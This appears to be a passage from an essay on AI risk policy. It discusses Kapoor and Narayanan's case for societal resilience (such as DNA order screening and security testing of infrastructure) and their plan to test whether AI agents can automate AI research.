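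Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon, and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with that reply, but they want to ask next how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

They favor a broad set of defenses against the dangers of AI, including alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defense and want to make it central. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly complains that people have detailed plans for building and aligning AI but hardly discuss how to prepare society for it.

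The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives examples of ways to build resilience. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, and governments could pay experts to look for security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids. Anyone can already download software that finds flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders have gained a great deal from it, partly because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites.

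Measures like these suit a disputed risk because they are worth taking even if its probability is low. Screening DNA orders helps whether the danger comes from AI or from a person with a textbook, and securing a hospital's computers helps even if AI stops improving. Someone can support both measures while believing, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. But a government dividing a limited budget between power grids and laboratories still needs some idea of which attack is more likely.

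Resilience also depends on many institutions working together, which Kapoor and Narayanan concede the American federal government does badly. It could greatly reduce the damage from a cyberattack or an engineered virus, but it would probably do much less against the kind of takeover Christiano describes. A forecaster who thinks such a takeover is fairly likely can support everything on the list and still find it inadequate.

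The disagreement then returns to how close such systems are, and Kapoor and colleagues want to gather evidence on this by testing whether AI can automate AI research. Most existing tests use tasks that a computer can score, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials, leading AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the trials regularly with newer models, and governments could decide now what they will do if reviewers start accepting the papers.
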